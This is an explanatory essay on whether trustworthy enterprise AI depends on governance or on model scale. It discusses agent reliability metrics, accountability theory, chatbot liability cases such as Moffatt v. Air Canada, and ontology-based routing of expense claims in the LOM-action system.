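# Trustworthy Enterprise AI: Governance or Model Scale?

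## The claim that governance matters more than model scale

Enterprise AI is artificial intelligence that an organisation uses in its own work, on its own data and under its own rules. It routes invoices, answers questions about contracts and increasingly takes actions, such as opening a support case or releasing a payment. Some researchers and companies hold that an organisation's trust in such a system should depend on how people govern it, not on the size of its model. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trustworthy enterprise AI "is not a property of model scale" but "a property of ontological governance". All eight authors work at Yonyou, a Chinese business software company, and the paper describes a system they built.

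Model scale means the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in a model, together with the amount of data and computation used to train it. Capability is how well a model performs tasks on average. It differs from scale because a newer model can be both smaller and more capable than an older one. Governance covers two different things, which are easiest to tell apart with an example.

### An expense claim

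Suppose a company's finance department files an expense claim for 42,000 yuan, and software has to send it to the right approver (an example adapted from Zhu and colleagues). The company has a chart of who may pass a claim to whom, but a current rule bars three positions on the chart from handling this kind of claim. With those positions excluded, the claim goes to the vice-president of operations and then to the chief financial officer. A program that ignores the rule can easily route the claim through someone who has no authority to sign it.

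A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to reply to prompts with text, could attempt this from a written description and return a name. More often, developers turn the model into an agent, which carries out several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a query to the personnel database for the managers above the finance department. The model only writes the request, and other software runs it and returns the result to the model as more text. That software is part of the scaffold, which also supplies the model's instructions, its memory and any checks on its output. Engineers also call the scaffold a harness, and *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "agent program".

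Nothing described so far contains the company's expense policy. A common way to supply it is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the scaffold searches the company's documents before the model answers and places the most relevant passages in the prompt. A more formal way is an ontology, a machine-readable statement of what things exist in a domain, how they relate and which rules hold among them. For example, a claim has an amount and a department, a department has a head, and nobody may approve their own claim. The model may or may not follow a retrieved passage, but ordinary software can execute a rule in an ontology, so it can remove the three barred positions from the chart before a route is chosen. Ontological governance means using an ontology in this way to limit what an AI system may treat as true, conclude or do.

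Institutional governance consists of the roles, approval rules, records, audits and sanctions by which an organisation and its regulators direct an AI system and answer for it. In the example, it includes the director who set the sign-off limits, the approval gate, which blocks payment until an authorised person approves it, and the audit trail, a record that would let an outsider later reconstruct why the claim went where it did. A company can have either kind of governance without the other. Many firms have strict sign-off rules but no ontology, and a firm can also have an elaborate ontology that nobody is responsible for.

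### Who makes the claim

Seck's argument in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) starts from institutions and relies little on ontologies. The paper considers decisions such as permit reviews and appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay. Seck argues that these decisions require reasoning that other people can inspect, under limits of authority that the software enforces. In an ordinary agent, the conversation determines those limits, so a sufficiently persuasive message can change them. Seck, an independent researcher, has built a system along the lines the paper proposes.

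Zhu and colleagues at Yonyou treat scale as irrelevant. Baciak and Cellucci (2026), of the company Ekta Inc., go further and argue in *The Institutional Scaling Law* that scale does harm past a certain size. They define "institutional fitness" as a weighted sum of capability, trust, affordability and sovereignty (roughly, compliance with demands for local control over data and models), and argue that it peaks at some model size and then declines, partly because larger models are harder to audit.

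*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), also by an independent researcher, makes a milder version of the claim, that trust depends on the whole system around the model. Sure imagines a customer-support agent that retrieves a superseded policy, or calls a tool with wider permissions than the employee it serves. Even if the model followed its instructions perfectly, people would probably record the result as a model failure and look for a better model.

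Companies that sell data and governance products make similar claims. Keyrus' *What is the real foundation of AI you can trust?* (2026) is a data consultancy's advertisement for its own webinar. *Enterprise AI's Missing Foundation* (Turner, 2026) reports the view of Rob Hanna, chief executive of the documentation firm Precision Content, that enterprise AI fails because of ungoverned documents, not weak models. In *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) CEO Alex Karp Frames Enterprise AI...* (Prior, 2026), the head of the data-analysis company Palantir argues that the industry's biggest obstacle is trust, not computing power or model size. Palantir doesn't develop large language models but sells software that runs on top of other companies' models, and The Information reported that its quarterly revenue had grown from $533 million to $1.9 billion in three years. The claim may still be true, but because these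 companies stand to gain from it, its frequent repetition in the trade press is not evidence for it.

### Necessity, comparison and replacement

The slogan "governance, not scale" combines three claims that need different evidence. Let *T*(*g*, *s*) be how much an organisation can justifiably trust a system with governance *g* and a model of scale *s*.

Necessity is the claim that no model is trustworthy without governance, meaning that *T*(0, *s*) stays below the organisation's threshold however large *s* becomes. Zhu and colleagues assert this when they write that enterprise AI "cannot be built on general-purpose LLMs [large language models] alone" and call their kind of ontology-driven simulation a prerequisite. The claim would be false if an organisation had good reason to trust even one ungoverned system.

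The comparison claim is that adding governance increases trust more than adding scale does. Keyrus makes this type of claim when it ranks the maturity of a company's data above the sophistication of the model. Testing the claim requires defining a unit of governance and its cost, then comparing the gain in *T* with the gain from spending the same money on a larger model. The answer can differ between companies because it depends on how much governance and scale each already has.

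Replacement is the claim that a small governed model beats a large ungoverned one. Zhu and colleagues adopt it as an engineering principle, advising developers to prefer a smaller model, fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) to work through the ontology, wherever such a model can do the job. They argue that a larger general model treats the company's conditions as "soft preferences". They would keep the largest models for work that small ones can't yet do, such as long documents, images and code. Baciak and Cellucci derive a related claim, that a group of small specialist models outdoes one very large model wherever trust and sovereignty carry more than half the weight.

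A simple calculation shows that necessity, comparison and replacement need not all hold together. Suppose trust were the lower of two scores out of ten, one for governance and one for the model's competence at the task. Necessity would hold, since a governance score of zero gives a trust score of zero. Comparison would fail for a company that scores 8 on governance and 3 on competence, because a better model would raise its trust score considerably while more governance would not raise it at all. Replacement would depend on how much governance the larger model had. The company's small model, with a trust score of 3, would beat a large model that scored 1 on governance and 9 on competence, but lose to one that scored 4 and 9. If trust were instead the sum of the two scores, replacement could hold while necessity failed, because a good enough model might reach the trust threshold without any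 governance. Nobody knows the true shape of *T*, so an experiment that supports one of the three claims leaves the other two open.

### The argument in four premises

Put together from the reasons these authors give, the argument runs as follows.

1. Trust in an organisation requires both reliability and accountability.
2. What counts as correct there depends on local facts and rules that are absent from training data.
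3. Scaling does not supply those facts and rules.
4. Accountability is a relation among people and institutions, so no property of a model supplies it.

A reliable system behaves consistently, robustly and predictably and does limited harm when it fails, which is more than a good average score. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision to others and bear the consequences. Seck demands both because institutions often have a legal duty to explain a decision in writing, citing specific factors, and because a wrong decision may do serious harm before anyone discovers it. Yet firms also trust spam filters and fraud detectors on their record, even though few of their staff could explain them. So the first premise looks strongest for decisions that somebody can contest, such as a refused expense claim. It would be supported by cases in which auditors or regulators rejected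 an accurate system because nobody could account for its decisions, and weakened by cases in which a long good record satisfied them.

The second premise is true of the expense claim, since no public text lists who can currently sign for 42,000 yuan at a particular company. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes the same point about the business process descriptions a company accumulates over the years. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) goes much further, arguing that most of what makes a firm effective is tacit knowledge, found in chat threads, voice notes and the gap between what the sales database records and what actually happened. It argues that a system without this knowledge cannot reason as the firm does, however capable the model. But the premise holds only to a degree, because tax law, accounting standards and the principle that nobody approves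 their own claim are all public.

A fair test needs facts that cannot have been in any model's training data. Gruenbaum and colleagues at the company Eon built such a test by generating a fictional company with its own sales records, support tickets and recorded calls. One question is what discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record lists zero. On a recorded call, however, a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to fifteen, and the tickets show four such months, so the correct answer is 15 percent. The example is a problem for advocates of ontologies as well as advocates of scale, because an ontology filled from the contract records would contain the zero.

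The word "supply" in the third premise could mean two things. The premise is close to trivial if it means that a larger model does not contain a private sign-off list. If it means that a larger model is no better at getting local facts right, the premise is substantial and may be false, because a more capable agent with access to the company's systems might find the policy, notice that a later one supersedes it and apply the later one. An experiment could test the second reading by holding the company's data and the scaffold fixed, changing only the model, and counting the errors that come from missing or misread local facts.

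Even if scale provides none of this, an ontology may not be necessary. RAG might be enough, or a page of policy pasted into the prompt. Keyrus replies that access to data does not establish what the data mean. Two colleagues who ask for last quarter's gross margin by product line can get different answers if their systems define the terms differently. Zhu and colleagues reply that a model may disregard a condition given as an instruction in the prompt. An experiment could test both replies by giving the same model the same rules, once as text and once as an ontology that software enforces.

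The fourth premise is conceptual, so no benchmark score could refute it. Seck takes the idea from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen: the legitimacy of a decision depends on how people reached it, under what authority and on what basis, and the explanation must remain available after the staff involved have left. If the expense claim goes to the wrong person, the company cannot discipline the model, and the finance director has to answer to the auditor. A better model helps by making fewer mistakes, but the director is still accountable for those it makes. The relevant legal and organisational evidence concerns whom courts and regulators hold responsible, whether an outsider can reconstruct a decision from the records, and whether the people named as responsible have the time and power to stop the system.

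This premise also creates a difficulty for Yonyou's argument, because an ontology, like a model, cannot be a party to an accountability relation. Zhu and colleagues call the display of the system's rules and operations its "primary accountability surface". Such a display can help an auditor, but only if there is an auditor and someone who must answer to them. The fourth premise therefore supports institutional governance directly, and ontological governance only as a means of producing good records.

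If all four premises hold, governance is necessary in the modest sense that something besides the model must provide the local rules and people must answer for the outcome. The premises do not establish that governance matters more than scale, which would require measured gains from spending on each. They also do not establish that governance can replace scale, since a small model can be too weak for the task regardless of governance.

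### The case for scale

The opposing view is that larger and newer models follow written rules more closely, make fewer errors and need less scaffolding, so much of what is called governance is a temporary fix. *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes this case for Anthropic, which sells access to models and has its own interest in the matter. It argues that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated. One of Anthropic's models tended to finish long tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in, so engineers added code that periodically cleared that text. A later model did not have this fault, so the code was no longer needed.

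University research supports the same conclusion for some kinds of work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared elaborate scaffolds with a single agent that had only a few basic tools, on tasks in which an AI builds machine-learning systems. With the same strong model and time limit, the elaborate scaffolds had no advantage. The paper connects this finding to *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computation win out in the long run. An ontology is the kind of hand-built knowledge that Sutton expected to lose to such methods. On this view, a company that spends a year encoding its approval rules will have duplicated what next year's model can do by reading the policy manual.

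The research is mixed. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that developer-supplied procedures still made a difference with GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong recent model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studied scaffolds that strong models wrote for weaker ones and concluded that a scaffold reallocates reasoning ability without replacing it. This complicates the replacement claim, because part of a small model's success inside such a scaffold comes from the large model that wrote the scaffold.

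Some scaffolding does not exist to make up for a model's weaknesses, and this matters more to an organisation. Code that clears a model's text compensates for a weakness and can be removed once the model no longer has it. A sign-off limit of 20,000 yuan does not depend on what the model cannot do, and companies set such limits for competent human staff too. Brilliantov and colleagues' tasks are scored but involve no approver, so they test only scaffolding that compensates for weaknesses. Anthropic recommends that a user confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and that developers give sensitive actions their own tools, whose use the scaffold can block, log and replay. However, a model can also do part of the gatekeeping. For tasks whose general direction the user already trusts, Anthropic describes an arrangement in which a second copy of the model judges whether a command is safe to run.

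## What reliability and accountability mean and how they are measured

The first premise of the argument is that an organisation can trust an AI system only if the system is reliable and someone is accountable for it. Engineers developed measures of reliability for aircraft, nuclear reactors and railway signals, while accountability is mostly a subject for political scientists, lawyers and philosophers. Researchers can measure an agent's reliability by running it many times, but they have to look at the people around it to find out whether anyone is accountable for it.

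### Four dimensions of reliability

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition does not yet fit AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and nobody can list in advance all the requests, web pages and tools an agent will meet. The Princeton University researchers instead propose twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They applied these measures to 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases.

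Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. To measure the consistency of outcomes, the Princeton team ran each task five times. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs on task *t* that succeed, outcome consistency over *n* tasks is

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an airline's agent correctly approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Then *p*ₜ is 0.6 and the task adds only 0.04. Two customers in identical circumstances could easily get different answers, which might expose the airline to a legal claim. Other measures of consistency compare the agent's actions on each run, their order and their cost.

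Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The changes tested were random tool failures, different data formats and reworded requests. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent when requests are reworded would score 0.75.

Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence helps people to anticipate its failures. One measure is calibration error. It sorts tasks into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence *c*ᵢ with the share of its tasks that succeeded, *a*ᵢ. If *w*ᵢ is the group's share of all tasks, the error is

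*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

and the calibration score is 1 − *E*. For example, if an agent that reviews code is always 90 percent confident but right only 55 percent of the time, *E* is 0.35. A team that automatically blocked any code change the agent was this sure about would block many good ones. Low calibration error is not enough, however. An agent that is 70 percent confident about everything, and right 70 percent of the time, has no calibration error at all, but its confidence gives no clue as to which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a success came with higher confidence than a failure.

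Safety here has the narrow meaning of limited harm when something goes wrong. If *v* is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a stated constraint, and *h* is the average severity of those violations, the safety score is

*S* = 1 − *v* × *h*

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Skipping an identity check counts as a violation even if the caller turns out to be the real customer, because an impostor could exploit the same gap.

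The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation on 4 percent. An organisation would want to see *v* and *h* separately and set a limit for each. In the Princeton study, a language model judged the violations, so the safety scores also contain that model's errors.

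### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical agents process expense claims. Agent A succeeds on every run of 90 percent of tasks and fails on every run of the rest. Agent B succeeds 90 percent of the time on each task. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would give them the same score.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
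| Chance of five successes in a row on a random task | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy when the majority of three runs decides | 90% | 97% |

Each of A's tasks adds 1 to the consistency sum, even the ones it always fails. Each of B's tasks adds (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and B's chance of succeeding five times in a row on a task is 0.9⁵. With only five runs per task, B's measured consistency would average about 0.71 rather than 0.64, because a few runs often look more uniform than the agent really is.

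A is easier to govern because the company can find out through testing where its errors are. If 1,000 claims arrive each month and A gets wrong only the tenth that are in foreign currencies, a few trials would reveal the pattern. The company could then send those 100 claims to a person and prevent all 100 errors. B's errors follow no pattern that could trigger an approval gate, so a review of any 100 claims would catch ten errors on average, and catching all of them would mean reviewing all 1,000 claims.

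This advantage depends on the failing tasks having something recognisable in common. A benchmark repeats identical tasks, but every real claim is a little different, so A's failures could look as random to the finance department as B's. A's failures also affect the same employees every month until somebody notices. If B's errors are independent of one another, the company can reduce them by running each claim three times and taking the majority answer, which would not reduce A's errors.

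High accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency, but it guarantees much less about the other dimensions of reliability. Advocates of scale might argue that reliability comes with capability, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at the limit but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. For outcome consistency, the advocates' case is stronger than that because it doesn't depend on perfection. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy, which is B's score, and 0.96 at 99 percent. On the other dimensions, an agent can do well on a benchmark and still fail when a user rewords the request, and its one error in a hundred may be the deletion of a database.

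### Silent errors

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on whether anyone notices it in time. In his work on institutional decisions, Seck uses the term "silent error" for a wrong decision that takes effect without being flagged for human review. If a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong and flags a share *f* of those errors before they take effect, its rate of silent errors is *e* × (1 − *f*). A better model can lower *e*, and better checks or a model that detects its own likely errors can raise *f*.

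Seck tested this on 11 appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay, comparing a purpose-built system with two that consisted only of prompts. Seck reports no silent errors for Seck's system and five and six for the others. The case-by-case results, however, show one more error for each system than the totals do. By that count, Seck's system decided nine of the 11 appeals correctly and made no silent errors, while the prompt-only systems decided five and four correctly and made six and seven silent errors.

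Even the corrected figures reveal little about how well Seck's system detects its own errors. It stopped seven of the 11 cases for human review, and only two of those seven decisions were wrong. A system that sent every case to a person would have no silent errors either, so the number of silent errors needs to be reported with the share of cases flagged. The prompt-only systems lacked Seck's routing step, and Seck chose the cases to expose weaknesses that the purpose-built system was meant to fix.

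How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely use coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reads the code first. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but Rabanser and colleagues would not let it act alone.

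### Accountability as a relation

The term "accountability" is often used loosely, but Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives a precise definition: a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, an auditor, a court or a journalist. In the misrouted expense claim, the finance director is the actor and the auditor is the forum.

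Bovens, writing in 2007 about European Union institutions, treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability. Without it, the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people, and bad publicity can end a career.

On this definition, accountability comes after a decision, when people answer for it. Ontologies and approval gates are not forms of accountability, because they control what happens in advance. Control and accountability do affect each other, because a director who expects an auditor's questions will probably set stricter limits.

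The fourth premise, that no property of a model supplies accountability, depends on this narrow definition. Bovens mentions a scholar who considers public services accountable when they are good, cheap and courteous. In that sense, a better model would make a company more accountable. Bovens avoids such broad meanings because they make it very hard to establish whether an official is subject to accountability at all. An argument about trust should avoid them too, because if good performance counted as accountability, the first premise would require reliability twice.

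The actor is often hard to identify, because many people contribute to a system and the person closest to a failure may not have made the decision that led to it. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning has made the problem worse, because companies now build products on models that other companies trained for general use. The misrouted claim may involve a model developer, a firm that built the scaffold, a consultant who wrote the ontology and an employee who forgot to enter a new rule, and each of them can blame the others.

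Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability: people excuse errors as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and software companies use licence terms to keep ownership while disclaiming liability. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet was a cause of the death, but it had no intentions and cannot be held accountable.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole, its most senior official, or every member responsible, or it can judge each person by their own contribution. The last is the fairest but requires the forum to find out who did what. Courts often hold the organisation responsible, which avoids that inquiry.

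### Explainability, traceability and liability

Accountability is easily confused with related ideas, and philosophers disagree about the boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes responsibility as overlapping with accountability, liability and blame. Bovens's definition of accountability helps to separate them, because responsibility, liability and blame each correspond to only one part of the relationship between actor and forum.

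An audit trail provides traceability, which helps the actor inform the forum. Seck's system, for example, writes each step to a ledger and computes a cryptographic fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Altering an entry later breaks the chain of fingerprints from that point on. Such a ledger protects the record but does not oblige anyone to discuss it with an auditor.

Explainability means that people can understand why a system produced a particular output. It helps the actor justify a decision and the forum question that justification. But an employee can receive an accurate explanation and still have no way to contest the decision. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues reject the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it describes accountability as a feature of the technology rather than as obligations between people.

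Legal liability is one of the consequences an actor may face. A company can be accountable without being liable, for instance when a regulator questions it in public but has no power to fine it. It can also be held liable and pay damages without explaining what it did.

### Chatbots in court

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how reliability and accountability differ in practice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite, and the airline refused the refund.

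Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

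Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal still held the company accountable, without anyone explaining the system or establishing whether it was a language model. The company could not protect itself with contract terms that it failed to produce. It also offered no evidence of the correct fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about a much larger system, holding Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a summary had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. European law gives search engines some protection from liability for other people's content, but the court treated the summaries as Google's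 own. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: the summaries use their own words, they contained claims found in no source, and the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy.

Google also argued that users can check the results for themselves. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report with approval that the court rejected this defence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient and gave weight to the fact that only Google could correct the underlying algorithm. The order is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal.

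Neither case required dividing responsibility among several parties, because Google built and ran its own system and Air Canada did not try to blame a supplier. After the Moffatt decision, lawyers at Pinsent Masons expected courts to look first to the company that uses a chatbot, especially when the other party is a consumer. They thought liability would be harder to settle where one company develops a tool and others use it. This is the usual arrangement in enterprise AI, where a firm often buys access to a model that it can't inspect or correct.

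The press can serve as a forum for accountability, as a court can. In June 2026, news outlets reported that a Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot had mistakenly offered to buy back a customer's car for the full balance of the loan. The mistake cost the dealership $5,000, according to the headline of *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026). *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (Autoblog, 2026) reports that the dealership honoured the offer after media scrutiny and now leaves such transactions to people. Journalists asked the questions, and the dealership faced consequences without a court order.

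All these disputes began with a wrong output. They show that forums will hold companies answerable for AI that fails, but not that anyone rejects an accurate system because nobody is accountable for it, so they support the fourth premise more than the first.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model handles a million expense claims a year and gets 99.99 percent of them right, but the company has made nobody answerable for its decisions. The model still gets a hundred claims a year wrong. Employees who complain are told that the system is extremely accurate and that some errors are unavoidable. No actor has to explain the decisions and no forum can demand an explanation, so accountability is absent even though the model is accurate. Its accuracy may even be used as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94 percent. As long as it performs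 as promised, its developers can describe each missed cancer as one of the expected errors.

This case supports the fourth premise but casts doubt on the first. If mistakes are small and easy to reverse, managers might reasonably trust the model on its record, as they would a spam filter. The hundred employees have less reason to trust it, and would have far less if the decisions concerned dismissals or medical treatment. The managers' trust also depends partly on people, because somebody must have measured the 99.99 percent and be able to explain how.

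In the opposite case, a model gets 40 percent of claims wrong but records every step. The finance director answers for it to an auditor, who reads the records and can have the director dismissed. The director is fully accountable, yet nobody should rely on the system. Accountability may improve reliability over time by putting pressure on the director to replace the system, but only if the auditor reads the records. Bovens likewise argues that publishing government information helps a forum but does not create one.

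### Answering for behaviour that nobody can explain

A serious objection to the fourth premise is that nobody can answer well for behaviour they cannot predict or explain, so accountability seems to depend on the model after all. If the finance director can only tell the auditor that the model chose the wrong approver for unknown reasons, the auditor learns nothing useful, and punishing the director would be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An AIhub essay adds that such people do the constant corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit.

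Part of the reply is that the director doesn't have to answer for the model's internal workings. Managers can't read their staff's thoughts, but they answer for their staff and can explain why they assigned a task, what limits they set and how they checked the work. Similarly, the director can answer for the decision to use the model, the tests done beforehand and the amount above which a person must approve a claim. Where even this would be unfair to an individual, the forum can hold the company responsible, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

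The reply only partly answers the objection, because the quality of the director's answers still depends on the model. With Agent A, the director can say that tests revealed a problem with foreign currencies and that a person now handles those claims, whereas with Agent B the director can say only that about one claim in ten goes wrong and that nobody knows which. An agent that reaches its answer by a different route each time is also harder to audit, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. The fourth premise is therefore safer in a weaker form: no property of a model is enough for accountability, although some make it easier to give a good account.

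If accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, it may need institutions by definition. The definition of reliability does not determine whether a better model, an ontology or a human reviewer would improve it most, so that has to be tested on actual systems.

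## How an ontology can govern an AI system

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed the word for something people design and build. The computer scientist Tom Gruber gave the best-known definition in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993), calling an ontology an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". The conceptualisation consists of the things people presume to exist in a subject area and the relationships among them. The specification is a written vocabulary for describing those things, with rules for using it consistently.

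### Classes, relations and constraints

The usual building blocks, as Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, explains, are classes, attributes and relations, with constraints on how they combine. In the expense example, claims, employees and positions are classes. A claim's amount is an attribute. Submitting and approving are relations between an employee and a claim. One constraint could be

∀*e* ∀*c*: submits(*e*, *c*) → ¬approves(*e*, *c*)

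which means that, for every employee *e* and claim *c*, an employee who submits the claim does not approve it. Software that adopts this ontology has to reject any record that breaks the rule. If the ontology also states that every travel claim is a claim, the rule covers travel claims without anyone having to write it again.

The software cannot take account of anything that the ontology's vocabulary cannot express. The Ontolog Forum, a community of ontology specialists, quotes the statement in Gruber's 1993 paper that what "exists" for such systems is exactly what can be represented. If an ontology has no way to record that an approver is on leave, the software will keep sending claims to that approver.

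In an interview, Gruber (2004) added that all practical ontologies mix formal parts, which software can enforce, with informal text that people have to interpret. The rule against approving one's own claim is formal, but a requirement that an expense have a reasonable business purpose would probably stay informal, so a person or a language model would still have to judge whether an expense meets it. Gruber also argued that, because people design ontologies for a purpose, they can worry less about whether an ontology is right and more about whether it is useful. That attitude suits data exchange better than governance, because an ontology that determines who can approve a payment is not useful unless it is right.

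### Schemas, graphs, glossaries and prompts

Companies already have several things that resemble an ontology.

| | In the expense example | What software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | "Approver: a person with authority to sign off a claim" | Find and display the text |
| Database schema | A table of claims with columns for amount, submitter and approver | Reject entries that break the table's format or its integrity rules |
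| Knowledge graph | A network of facts, such as which position passes claims to which | Follow the links from one position to another |
| Policy in a prompt | "Do not send expense claims to these three positions" | Give the text to a model, which may or may not follow it |
| Ontology | Definitions of claims, positions and approval, with the rule against approving one's own claim | Check records against the rule and draw inferences from it |

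The boundaries between ontologies, glossaries, schemas and knowledge graphs are not sharp. Gruber accepts that even a glossary can serve as a very simple ontology. An ontology is more abstract than a database schema. A personnel database may identify an employee by a key number that means nothing elsewhere, and the finance database may use a different number for the same person. An ontology describes the employee independently of either database, so one rule can cover both. In the strict sense, an ontology holds the types and rules that the particular facts in a knowledge graph must fit, but many companies and researchers, including Yonyou, use "ontology" for the two together.

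The easiest option is to write a policy in a prompt. Bakal (2026), of Yahoo, argues in *Knowledge Activation* that such instructions are brittle, because they are hard to combine or track across versions and eventually outgrow the space available. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, of which only 14.5 percent stated any governance or security constraints. Bakal's remedy includes validators, short scripts that check an agent's work against a company standard, but it does not require an ontology. A script could stop an employee from approving their own claim just as well as an ontology could. The advantage of an ontology over a collection of scripts is that many programs can share one definition, which the company can change in one place.

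### From a business event to a decision

LOM-action (short for "large ontology model"), the system that Zhu and colleagues built at Yonyou, shows how an ontology can be used in making decisions. The enterprise ontology contains a graph of the company's approval structure and the rules that apply to it. Each node in the graph is a department or position, and each edge is a permitted hand-off between two of them. The system can read the ontology but cannot change it while making a decision. When a business event arrives, the software makes a temporary copy of the graph.

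In the expense example, the event is a short data record with the finance department as its source, "expense" as its type and 42,000 yuan as its amount. The system then goes through three phases.

1. **Parsing.** The event has a field for the type of approval, and this activates a rule in the ontology: exclude every node whose field *ijudgemethod* has a value other than 1. The system turns the rule into a short program that finds those nodes, deletes them and looks for the shortest path to the chief financial officer.
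2. **Simulation.** The search finds three such nodes, B, C and F. The system deletes them from the copy, which shrinks from 17 nodes and 26 edges to 14 nodes and 19 edges.
3. **Decision.** A shortest-path algorithm runs on the smaller graph. It returns a route from the finance department to the vice-president of operations and then to the chief financial officer, and the system sends the claim that way.

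To put the deletion formally, let *G* = (*V*, *E*) be the original graph, with nodes *V* and edges *E*, and let *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ be the active conditions. The restricted graph is *G*′ = (*V*′, *E*′), where

*V*′ = {*v* ∈ *V* : *r*₁(*v*), …, *r*ₖ(*v*) are all true}

*E*′ = {(*u*, *v*) ∈ *E* : *u* ∈ *V*′ and *v* ∈ *V*′}

A node is kept only if it meets every condition, and an edge is kept only if both its ends are. The expense claim has one condition, that a node's *ijudgemethod* equals 1. Seven edges were removed automatically because each had at least one end at a removed node (B, C or F).

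The rule depends on the type of claim, so a claim for 42 yuan would take the same route as the one for 42,000. A sign-off limit based on the amount would need its own condition. A ban on certain positions is also the easiest kind of rule to express by deletion. To make every claim pass through a compliance office, the software would have to delete every edge that bypasses it.

If the conditions exclude every node, the system reports that no valid path exists and records the reason. This is useful because a model working from a written description might have named someone anyway.

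Other events add new nodes, Δ*V*, and edges, Δ*E*, to the graph, which becomes (*V* ∪ Δ*V*, *E* ∪ Δ*E*). In a second example, a reorganisation adds eight auditor roles and 11 edges. Each edge joins two roles that share a client and so cannot have the same audit slot. LOM-action had no ready-made function for assigning slots, so the language model worked out the schedule itself. It was right in only 46 percent of tests of this task.

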